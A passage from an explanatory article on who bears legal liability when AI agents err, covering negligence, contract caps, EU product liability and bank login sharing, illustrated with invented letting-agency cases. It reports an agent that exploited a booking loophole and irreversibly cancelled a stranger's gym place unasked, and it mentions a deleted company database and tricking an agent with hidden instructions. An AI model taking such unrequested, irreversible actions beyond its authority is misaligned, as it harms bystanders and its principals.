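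Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge in *Quoine*, would have asked how a reasonable person would have reacted on seeing the trades at the time. This test seems better for an organisation without technical staff. The letting agency's bookkeeper could tell that a £48 pump was a mistake without reading any code, and a court could judge what she would have noticed without working out what the integrator was thinking. The test is also close to the wording of UNCITRAL's exception, "could reasonably be expected to have known". However, the majority's approach is the law in Singapore.

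### Giving an agent the bank login

Banks face a similar problem when an agent signs in with a customer's password, because the bank may not be able to tell that the customer is absent. On an earnings call on 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase executives said that customers could face liability if an agent using their login took an unwanted action, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). They were warning of a risk, not stating a rule that customers bear every loss. In a statement in Hong (2026), *‘You don't want rogue agents'*, the bank says that when it detects an outside agent trying to get in with a customer's credentials, "we do not allow it", but it does not say who pays for any losses.

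Bank of America emailed its customers a similar warning, saying they could be responsible for what happens after they voluntarily give an agent access, subject to applicable consumer protections (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). In the US, those protections generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the login to the person who made it, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. They also cover only personal accounts, so a small business has less protection. Sharing a login can also break the customer's contract with the bank, an Axios reporter explains in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026).

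The invented letting agency's integrator used an authorised connection instead, which lets the bank see that software is acting and restrict what it can do. Some American banks allow or are considering connections that can view an account but not move money. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital lets customers' AI assistants place trades, but the customer has to approve each one and the assistants cannot make payments. Such limits work like limits on an agent's actual authority, but the bank can enforce them. They would not have helped with the plumber, because the agency had given its agent permission to pay him.

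### A refund that nobody approved

In another invented case at the letting agency, a tenant has no heating for nine days in November and writes to ask for compensation. The AI agent replies in the agency's name: "We will refund £450, half of this month's rent, within 14 days." Nobody approved the refund, and the agent's instructions don't mention refunds. The director finds out two weeks later, when the tenant asks where her money is.

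The director can't disown the message by blaming the software, and it doesn't help much that the offer surprised everyone at the agency. It matters more whether the tenant should have realised that something was wrong. Half a month's rent is generous for nine cold days, but believable, and she had arranged repairs through the same agent for months. The case would be different if the agent had offered £45,000, or if she had used hidden instructions to trick it into making the offer.

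Even a genuine promise is generally enforceable in England and other common-law countries only if the other person gave something in return. If the tenant agreed to drop her complaint in exchange for the £450, she probably has a contract. If the agent simply offered the money, she may not, although a court could still protect her if she had relied on the offer, for example by paying £450 less rent the next month. If the agent had instead wrongly told her that her tenancy agreement entitled her to a refund, that would be a false statement like the one Moffatt received. She could then claim only what she lost by believing it, such as the cost of a hotel she would not otherwise have booked.

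The rent belongs to the property owner. The letting agency is legally the owner's agent, and the owner had authorised it to arrange repairs but not to refund rent. However, the owner had also put the agency in charge of collecting rent and handling complaints, so the tenant could reasonably assume it could agree a refund (apparent authority). In that case the owner may have to honour the promise and can then claim the £450 from the agency for exceeding its instructions. If a court found no apparent authority, the tenant might claim against the agency for wrongly presenting itself as able to speak for the owner. The agency probably ends up paying in both cases, and whether it can pass on any of the loss depends on its contract with the integrator.

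If the director pays the refund without comment, with the owner's consent, that would ratify the promise and give tenants more reason to trust the agent's next offer. The director could instead pay it as an exception and tell all tenants in writing that the agent can book repairs but only staff can agree refunds. That notice would probably be more effective than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, which leaves tenants to check everything themselves. It gives them a specific limit on the agent's authority, like the one the customer overheard in the furniture shop. But if the agency keeps paying refunds the agent has promised, tenants will have good reason to ignore the notice.

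## When an agent causes harm to an outsider

The tenant in the refund case was dealing with the letting agency, but an outsider may never have heard of it. Outsiders usually have to claim in negligence, the law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. This is a problem for an organisation that doesn't understand its agent, because it may have tried to be careful without knowing what care required.

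Suppose that on a Friday evening, a tenant of the invented letting agency reports water coming from under her bath. The AI agent replies that the leak isn't urgent, tells her she can keep using the bath, and books a plumber for Wednesday. On Sunday, the ceiling of the flat below collapses and ruins £6,000 of the neighbour's belongings.

To win a negligence claim against the agency, its integrator or the model provider, the neighbour has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the damage, and that the law compensates that kind of damage.

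### Who owed the neighbour a duty

English courts have decided very few cases about harm caused by AI. The best guide to what they might do is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 Legal Statement on unintended harm. The taskforce is a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and academics. The Statement isn't binding, but Whittaker, who advised the drafters, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts and lawyers have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

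The taskforce concluded that English law can already deal with most harm from AI. Software can't be liable, so a court has to look for the people and companies responsible for it. Matthew Lavy, one of the drafters, told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is always a user, "someone who has decided to deploy AI".

The letting agency probably owed the neighbour a duty of care, because it had taken charge of repairs in the flat above and any letting agent would know that a leak there could reach hers. Using AI makes little difference to whether a duty exists. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes patients the same duty whether or not software helps to read their scans.

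The integrator, which the taskforce calls an application developer, may also owe a duty. The developer of the radiologist's software could owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The letting agency's integrator is in a similar position because it built an agent that answers tenants at weekends, when nobody at the agency reads the replies.

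A developer is also more likely to owe a duty if it has sent out updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman call this somewhat surprising, because it seems to punish developers for being helpful. They expect the effect to be small, since leaving a known fault unfixed makes both an accident and a finding of carelessness more likely.

Model providers are the least exposed to liability. General-purpose models have so many uses that a provider can often say it couldn't have foreseen the one that caused harm. The taskforce thought a provider was unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. But a provider that advertises its model for customer service would find it harder to argue that a repairs assistant was unforeseeable.

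### How much care was enough

In January 1944 a string of barges broke loose in New York harbour, and one of them struck a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless.

Hand's answer depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P), and the size of the loss if the accident happens (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

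B < P × L

He decided that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight.

An AI agent that answers tenants unsupervised all weekend raises much the same question. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that the invented agency's AI agent misjudges a leak and a ceiling collapses, at a cost of £6,000. The expected loss is 0.2 × £6,000 = £1,200 a year. The table compares two precautions, again with invented figures. The figures for the second assume that the first is already in place, so that the second is judged fairly.

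| Precaution | Cost per year | Yearly chance of a collapse | Expected loss avoided | Owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert someone on call to every message about water | £400 | Falls from 20% to 2% | £1,080 | Yes |
| Also pay someone to read all messages overnight | £25,000 | Falls from 2% to 1% | £60 | No |

Rare accidents can matter more than common ones. If there were also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the agent would misjudge a gas leak and someone would die as a result, and a court valued that loss at £2 million, the expected loss would be £2,000 a year. An alert for messages about gas would then be worth more than the one for water, even though the accident would probably never happen.

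Courts seldom do this calculation. English judges weigh the likelihood of harm, its seriousness and the cost of preventing it without using a formula, and Hand accepted in a later case that these quantities can rarely be measured. The formula is more useful for considering which precautions would have cost little compared with the harm they would have prevented.

It also helps with an organisation that doesn't know how often its agent makes mistakes, because finding out about a risk is itself a precaution. The letting agency's director could not have known the 20% figure, but a property manager could have given the agent 50 old messages about leaks and read its answers. This would have taken only an afternoon and required no knowledge of software.

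### Does ignorance lower the standard?

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire, which it did. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement and should not be penalised for lacking greater intelligence, but the court judged him by what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. A driver's inexperience doesn't make a crash any less harmful to the person hit, and in *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971) the Court of Appeal similarly held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one.

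However, the letting agency does not have to be as skilled as a software engineer. In a 1938 case about ear piercing, the court did not expect a jeweller to meet a surgeon's standard of hygiene. A court would probably compare the agency with a reasonably careful letting agency that uses AI to answer tenants. Such an agency might not know how a language model works, but it would be aware of this gap and get advice.

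The taskforce went further for professionals, saying that if they do not understand an AI tool well enough, this supports an argument that they could not have used it with reasonable care (Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026, an article on medical claims). The understanding required seems to be practical. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, describes it as being able to explain how the intended use of the AI benefits the client.

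The taskforce also thought that a professional would probably breach their duty by failing to investigate an AI system before using it, especially if the system was new or its provider untested. An agent built by a two-person integrator could meet both conditions. Failing to oversee the system's output is likely to be negligent too.

A court would look at guidance from the relevant profession when setting the standard of care. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, whose members include many property managers, has published guidance on using AI. The guidance does not bind a letting agency outside the institution, but the neighbour's lawyers could use it to show what careful property managers do.

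Avoiding AI also carries some risk, because the taskforce said a professional could be negligent for failing to use it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of an auditor checking a business with too many similar transactions for anyone to review individually. This risk is remote for the letting agency, whose staff can easily read a message about a leak.

### Relying on a competent supplier

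In *Haseldine v. Daw* (1941), a landlord's lift fell to the bottom of its shaft and injured a man visiting a tenant. The landlord knew nothing about lifts and had hired competent engineers to maintain this one. The Court of Appeal held that he had done enough, because someone without technical skill has to get and follow good technical advice rather than rely on their own judgement. The engineers, who had repaired the lift badly, were liable to the visitor.

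In *Woodward v. Mayor of Hastings* (1945), a child slipped on an icy school step after a cleaner had swept the snow off it. The court took a different view of this simple work, since people can tell whether a step is slippery without an expert.

An AI agent involves both kinds of work. The letting agency could reasonably rely on a competent integrator to connect the agent to the inbox and keep its passwords safe. But deciding which leaks are urgent is part of the agency's own business, and its property managers could have seen at once that the reply about the bath was wrong. Hiring the integrator would probably not excuse the agency for failing to check answers of that kind, or for continuing to use the agent after earlier mistakes.

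Employers are often liable for wrongs their staff commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The taskforce concluded that it can't apply to software, because it requires a wrong by another person. If the letting agency's property manager had read the reply about the bath and carelessly let it stand, the agency could be liable for her carelessness. If no employee was careless, the neighbour has to show that the agency itself was, for example in how it chose or supervised the AI agent.

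Some duties stay with an organisation even when someone else does the work. Hospitals owe such a duty to their patients, and employers owe their staff a safe system of work. The taskforce gives the example of a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, although it can seek a contribution from them. Mishcon de Reya add that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool to be used.

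These duties are rare. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) says that the Supreme Court's leading case makes an organisation liable for harm caused by its contractor's negligence. That leaves some doubt about whether the organisation is liable when an AI tool goes wrong although nobody who made it was careless. The neighbour probably can't rely on such a duty, because she was never in the letting agency's care. An employee of the agency might be able to, for instance if the AI agent sent her alone to a flat after being told that the electrics there were dangerous.

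### Proving the cause

The neighbour also has to show that her ceiling would probably have survived if the agency had taken proper care. Suppose the reply had gone to someone on call, but every plumber in town was busy until Monday. The agency could argue that the ceiling would have collapsed anyway. The neighbour could answer that a competent person would have told the tenant to stop using the bath and turn off the water. She needs the messages to make this argument, but not an explanation of how the model works.

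It is harder to prove that different instructions from the integrator would have changed the agent's reply. The taskforce suggested filling such gaps with experiments. An expert could send the same message to the agent 100 times with the original instructions and 100 times with better ones. If the agent called the leak urgent in 5 runs with the original instructions and 96 with the better ones, a court could conclude that the original instructions probably caused the error. But the expert needs the same version of the model, which the provider may have changed or withdrawn since January.

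Organisations have a reason to keep records, because a missing log can count against the party that should have kept it. English courts may treat a claimant's evidence generously, and a defendant's critically, if the defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. Mandagere reports that the taskforce thought this might happen if a developer failed to record inputs that it should have recorded, or if a professional failed to write down why they relied on an answer.

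Sometimes several parties are careless and each can say that the harm would have happened even if it had been careful. For example, if three factories release waste into a river and the waste from any two is enough to poison it, each factory can say that the other two would have poisoned the river anyway. English law can still hold each liable for having "materially contributed" to the damage, and the taskforce saw no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. This rule might help if an integrator, a model provider and a letting agency had each missed the same fault.

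The taskforce also mentioned the more radical approach of *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), in which workers had breathed in asbestos at several jobs. Scientists could not determine which exposure had caused their cancer, so the House of Lords held that it was enough to prove that each employer had materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman point out that courts have not used this approach outside personal injury, so it is unlikely to help someone claiming for water-damaged furniture.

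A court could reduce the neighbour's damages for contributory negligence if she saw water dripping on Saturday and left her laptop under it. The letting agency could face the same argument if it sued its integrator. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes two of the taskforce's examples: a user who ignores instructions and warnings, and one who fails to intervene "when errors first emerged". An organisation that never looks at its agent's work risks doing both.

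### A stranger's place in a fitness class

The letting agency had asked its agent to answer tenants, but an agent can also harm someone by doing something nobody asked for. In August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had told his AI agent, OpenClaw, to book him into a popular gym class. The agent found a way to book classes far earlier than the gym allowed. When Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, raised the idea of moving up, the agent cancelled the booking of the person in first place.

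Accounts differ on what Andrew said. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list, while Schneier, in *AI Genie in the Wild*, reports that he asked whether it was possible. This matters because a person who only asks a question has not authorised anything. In both versions, he did not ask the agent to remove anyone. The agent described the cancellation as a test, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, noted that the agent could not reverse it.

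The gym's booking software made this possible because it never checked whether the person cancelling a booking had made that booking, as The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains. A court dividing responsibility could therefore consider Andrew, the makers of the agent and the makers of the booking software. The stranger lost too little for a lawsuit, but an agent could do the same to a patient waiting for a hospital appointment.

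Under English law, liability would depend largely on whether the agent's act was foreseeable. The taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It compared an autonomous AI system to a child, whose deliberate acts do not usually relieve a careless adult of responsibility. It thought a developer was unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses its system, just as a knife maker is not generally liable for a stabbing. The exceptions were if the system was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse.

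Whether an act was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of act. Hardly anyone would have predicted that an agent would cancel a stranger's gym booking as a test. But the act was foreseeable if it is described as finding a loophole that technically achieves a goal, because the Australian Signals Directorate had already warned organisations that agents may do this. Each published incident makes it harder for the next organisation to say that it had no warning.

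Mandagere reports that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would go wrong. Courts have not always required this much foresight. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy was badly burned when one fell in and exploded. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. If the kind of harm was predictable, it is therefore a weak defence that it happened in an unpredictable way, unless this also means that no reasonable precaution would have helped.

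According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce admits that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops further. Providers' liability is therefore most uncertain for agents that need little supervision.

### Losses that are only money

Negligence law readily compensates losses like the neighbour's furniture. Many mistakes by AI agents cost people money without damaging anything, and those losses are much harder to recover. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), builders cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on the metal it would have melted during the rest of the power cut, because that loss did not come from damage to its property.

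Suppose the letting agency's AI agent mistakenly marked an electrician as unreliable and stopped offering him work. He might lose thousands of pounds, but unless he had a contract that promised him work, he would probably have no claim in negligence. One reason is that a single error can cost many people money, and courts are reluctant to make one careless party compensate them all.

The main exception is for careless statements that someone reasonably relies on. If the agent wrongly told another landlord that a former tenant had always paid on time, that landlord might be able to claim the rent he lost by believing it. The taskforce thought a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own, much as the Canadian tribunal did in *Moffatt*, if the business presented the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A court would be unlikely to treat the model provider or the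 integrator as having made the statement.

Enyo Law point out that no English court has yet decided whether AI can make a statement on behalf of a legal person. A clear notice that AI wrote the text and nobody checked it makes liability less likely. But an unchecked reference is of little use to a landlord, so an agency that wants people to trust its references can't rely on such a notice. Fraud is harder to prove than carelessness, because it requires a person who intended the false statement to deceive or didn't care whether it was true.

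### Blaming the AI in an American court

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, so it covers the model provider, the integrator and the deployer. An organisation that doesn't understand its agent therefore can't defend itself there by saying that the agent acted by itself.

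The law bars very little else. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, and the person suing still has to prove every part of the claim. The banned defence was already weak. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records no defendant who had succeeded with it and gives only one example of an attempt, Air Canada's.

Business groups feared that courts would read California's ban on the "AI did it by itself" defence too widely and exclude any evidence about how an AI system worked. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to make clear which defences remain (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 316*, 2025). Courts will still have to separate the banned defence from the argument that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, which the law allows. In practice, a defendant will need to present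 evidence of what people knew and did, such as the tests the agent had passed.

Evidence of other people's fault, known as comparative fault, may matter most to a small deployer. Suppose the ceiling had fallen on the neighbour in California, leaving her with $10,000 in medical bills and $20,000 in damages for pain, and a jury put 60% of the fault on the integrator and 40% on the letting agency. She could collect the full $10,000 for medical bills from either, but only $8,000 of the damages for pain from the agency. If the agency paid all the medical bills, it could ask the integrator to reimburse 60% of them. The agency would need evidence of what the integrator did wrong, and most of that evidence would be in the integrator's files.

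Model providers could face more claims if courts made them strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to do this under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he expects that people who sue will have to show negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. Negligence is difficult to show while the industry is still working out what precautions are reasonable, but Calo thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing, much as it has in computer security.

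Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is less worried that fault will be hard to prove. If a driverless car runs a red light, she told Axios, a court may infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. The same reasoning could help the neighbour, since telling someone with a leak to keep using the bath is plainly bad advice. But a court could not use it to determine whether the model provider, the integrator or the agency was at fault.

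### When the supplier is the one sued

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, shows how an outsider can sue the supplier directly. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and none of them hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

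Workday replied that it was not the employer and only supplied software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to proceed because Mobley alleged that employers had given Workday the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. That could make Workday the employers' agent in the legal sense, and so directly liable under the discrimination laws. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, who could choose to join it. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

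The case concerns discrimination law, so it doesn't show that a supplier owes outsiders a duty of care in negligence. The reasoning still matters to small organisations because it depends on what the supplier does for its customers. A company that sells a spreadsheet has not taken over anyone's hiring, but an integrator whose agent decided which tenants the letting agency accepted would be closer to Workday's position. The agency would still be liable, since employers and landlords remain answerable for their own discrimination, but a rejected applicant could also sue the integrator.

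### Defective software in the European Union

People in the EU can already claim for injuries from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The old rules, from 1985, left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The new rules apply to products that enter the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. An older agent generally stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

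A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by the same date. If a country misses the deadline, people there generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. National laws may also differ on some points, such as whether a manufacturer is liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. An exception for such defects could matter a great deal for AI models, whose faults often appear only in use.

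A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component. If the invented letting agency were in Dublin, the integrator would probably count as the manufacturer of the agent, and the model provider as the manufacturer of a component. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for that product.

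The agency might count as a manufacturer too. The definition includes anyone who presents themselves as a product's maker by putting their own name or trademark on it. An agency might do this by giving tenants an app under its own brand. The definition also includes anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured", which could cover a firm that orders a custom-made agent, even if nobody there could have built it. A firm that buys a standard agent and uses it under the supplier's name is less exposed.

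If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies then have to settle their shares among themselves. They can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person, so a term in the integrator's agreement with the agency would not affect the neighbour's claim.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect. Once the neighbour has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the neighbour shows that a defect is likely. In England, the strict liability rules cover AI only as part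 of a physical product, such as a robot, so she would have to show that someone had been careless. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that limit.

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes
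- destroyed or corrupted data that they do not use for professional purposes

If the falling ceiling destroyed the neighbour's laptop, which held her family photographs and her clients' accounts, she could claim for the laptop and the photographs but not for the accounts. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify without one of the listed kinds of harm.

The directive therefore gives a small business almost no help when its own agent causes it a loss. The letting agency could not use it to recover a second £480 sent to a plumber, because the loss is purely financial and the agency is a company. PocketOS could not have used it to claim for its deleted database, nor could the car rental firms for their lost bookings. However, a small business can be sued under the directive if it counts as the manufacturer of an agent that injures someone. To recover its own losses,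 it has to rely mainly on its contracts with the agent's suppliers.

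## How contracts divide the loss among the suppliers and the organisation

The letting agency has a contract with its integrator, and the integrator has one with the model provider, but the agency usually has no contract with the model provider. If the agent loses the agency's money, the agency has to claim from the integrator, which can then try to recover what it paid from the model provider. At each step, a liability cap (a contract term that limits how much one party can recover from the other) may block most of the claim.

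The agency normally can't claim under a contract between its suppliers, because in general only the parties can enforce it. English law lets two companies give an outsider rights under their contract, but suppliers tend to rule this out. OpenAI, for example, tells its business customers that nothing in their agreement "will give rise to any right or cause of action" for anyone else. The model provider's cap on liability doesn't bind the agency either, since the agency never agreed to it. But without a contract with the provider, the agency would have to sue in negligence, which rarely compensates purely financial losses.

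### What the model providers promise

Three large model providers cap liability at 12 months' fees. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These terms took effect in June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a website that uses AI to help track changes to online terms. OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 set the same limit, and ConductAtlas reports that the version dated 1 January 2026 kept it. Google Cloud's standard terms also cap liability at this level. An integrator that pays €500 a month for a model can therefore recover at most €6,000 from the provider, whatever the agent did.

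The table compares the main terms. It also draws on OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, and Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, which reproduces part of Google's wording.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, but no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees |
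| Promise about quality | None ("as is") | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | None beyond what the law requires |
| Indemnity covers | Other people's intellectual-property claims | Other people's intellectual-property claims | Other people's intellectual-property claims |
| Indemnity excludes | Combinations with other technology, the customer's own data, trademarks | Combinations with other products, modified outputs, trademarks | Unpaid use, use after notice of a claim, trademarks |
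| Checking outputs | Customer decides "where human review is appropriate" | Customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" | No indemnity if the customer bypasses tools for responsible use |
| Agents' actions | Customer is responsible for "all activity under its account" | Customer is responsible for "actions they take and content they share" | Customer covers claims against Google over breaches involving its agents |
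| Cap for test versions | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | No liability | $25,000 or the normal cap, whichever is less |

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss if a stated event happens. Google Cloud says its indemnity covers claims such as copyright infringement. This might help if a photographer complained that a picture the agent had made for an advert copied hers, but it would not help a property owner whose rent went to a fraudster. Even copyright claims may not always be covered for agents, because Anthropic and OpenAI exclude claims that arise from combining their services with other companies' technology, as an agent does when it writes adverts and posts them on a property website.

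Customers also indemnify the model providers. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer has to cover claims that outsiders bring against OpenAI over the customer's applications. If a property owner sued OpenAI because of the agent, OpenAI could ask the two-person integrator to pay. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the integrator could owe OpenAI much more than OpenAI would owe the integrator for an ordinary fault. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, mainly for claims about the customer's data and about use that breaks Anthropic's rules. ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended the indemnity its customers give to include breaches involving AI agents.

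The integrator may not recover even the €6,000, since it first has to show that the model provider broke a promise. Anthropic does not promise accurate outputs, so a wrong answer is not in itself a breach. OpenAI's promise about documentation gives customers slightly more to rely on. If the documentation described a setting that blocks payments to new accounts, and the setting didn't work, the integrator would have a specific complaint. It would still have to weigh the cost of a claim. Anthropic's customers in the UK and the EU have to take disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin, which could easily cost more than €6,000.

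Some losses don't count towards a claim. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude indirect losses, such as profits the customer would have made later, and Anthropic also lists lost data as an exclusion. A company that lost its database, as PocketOS did, might be unable to claim for its most serious loss under Anthropic's terms.

The terms for test versions matter because new agent features often start as "beta" or "preview" releases. The letting agency might not know that its integrator had used one. If it had, the amount the integrator could recover under Anthropic's terms would fall from €6,000 to $1,000.

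Liability caps are common across the industry. TermScout, a contract-analysis company, and Stanford's CodeX centre reported in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their liability. Only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual-property claims, and 17% of the contracts promised that the product would match its documentation. By that measure, OpenAI's terms are better than most. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* found similar caps on 285 of 352 online platforms (81%), although the count was automated and many of the platforms do not sell AI.

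### Who agreed to watch the agent

OpenAI has a separate clause for its agents, which it calls dots. Customers must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", set limits, and review what the agents do. Customers are also responsible for any purchases and must monitor their accounts for mistakes. ConductAtlas dates these duties to 30 September 2026. A firm that has been using an OpenAI agent since the summer may therefore have taken on new duties without anyone reading about them.

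The model provider's customer is often an integrator, which has its own reasons to pass the work of checking outputs on to its customers. For example, IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, tells customers that outputs "are not tested, verified, endorsed or guaranteed to be accurate" and that they should check all of them. Customers must also follow the terms of the other companies behind the AI features.

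Suppliers pass duties down the chain, but they don't always pass on the protection they receive. IPsoft gives no indemnity for copyright claims about outputs. A company in its position might have such an indemnity from a model provider, but its customers would have none unless it chose to offer one. The letting agency could therefore take on every duty that the model provider gave the integrator without getting any of the protection.

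### Integrators and managed service providers

Small integrators rarely publish their contracts, so there is little evidence about what they contain. A typical one promises reasonable skill and care, caps liability at about a year's fees or a small multiple of them, and excludes faults in other companies' products. The promise of skill and care covers only how the integrator works, so an integrator that followed good practice has kept it even if the agent later makes an expensive mistake, such as paying the wrong person. The customer has to show what a competent integrator would have done differently, and usually needs another integrator to say so.

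A managed service provider's contract normally lists the devices and systems the provider looks after and sets how quickly it must respond to problems. If the list leaves out the agent, the provider has no duty to monitor it. The fractional head of technology has a separate contract, usually with its own limits.

These contracts can leave a loss that neither supplier has to cover. Suppose a fraudster's email gets past the letting agency's spam filter and the AI agent acts on it. The integrator may have excluded faults in the email system, while the managed service provider may have excluded software that it didn't install. The provider also probably promised only to run a filter, not to stop every fraudulent message. Under these terms, the agency has no claim against either.

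### The missing €400,000

Suppose the invented letting agency is in Dublin and now also allows its AI agent to send rent to the property owners. A fraudster writes to the agency posing as its largest client, an investment company with several blocks of flats, and asks it to pay future rent into a new bank account. The AI agent updates the client's details and, on the next payment day, sends €400,000 to the fraudster.

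The integrator had agreed that whenever bank details changed, the agent would wait until someone at the agency had phoned the client, but it never built that check. By the time the client asks about the rent, the money has gone, and the agency has to replace it because it belonged to the client.

The integrator's contract with the agency caps its liability at €30,000. The model provider's cap is €6,000, which it owes to the integrator. If both caps hold, the agency recovers at most €30,000 and bears at least

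€400,000 − €30,000 = €370,000

even though the integrator was at fault. The model provider's €6,000 makes no difference to the agency. If the integrator could recover it, the integrator's own cost would fall from €30,000 to €24,000. It probably couldn't in this case, since the missing check was its own mistake.

The next table changes the facts. It assumes that the model provider also broke a promise, and it ignores insurance and legal costs.

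| Situation | Most the integrator pays | Most the model provider pays the agency | Least the agency bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual chain | €30,000 | €0 | €370,000 |
| Agency holds the model account itself | €30,000 | €6,000 | €364,000 |
| Integrator is insolvent and pays its creditors 10% | €3,000 | €0 | €397,000 |
| Integrator is insolvent, and agency holds the model account | €3,000 | €6,000 | €391,000 |
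| A court rejects the integrator's cap, but the firm has only €50,000 | €50,000 | €0 | €350,000 |

An agency that opens its own account with the model provider gains a claim against the provider worth up to €6,000, but the most it can claim from the integrator may fall by the same amount. If the integrator's cap is a year's fees, and €6,000 of those fees paid for the model, the cap falls from €30,000 to €24,000 once the agency pays for the model directly. The two caps together are still €30,000. The agency also takes on the customer's duties, including any indemnity to the model provider. The better reasons for holding the account are practical. The agency receives the model provider's notices, and it can hire another integrator without asking the old one for access.

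If the integrator is insolvent, the agency has to share the integrator's remaining assets with the other creditors. Those assets include any claim the integrator has against the model provider, so the agency can't simply collect the €6,000 for itself.

The order of claims can matter for customers that buy through a reseller but also have a contract with the company that runs the service. Under Google Cloud's terms, Google is not liable to the extent that the customer "has claimed damages from Reseller" for the same event. Because the exclusion covers damages claimed, whether or not the customer received them, a customer that demanded the full loss from a failing reseller could weaken its claim against Google, which is better able to pay.

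### Why suppliers cap what they owe

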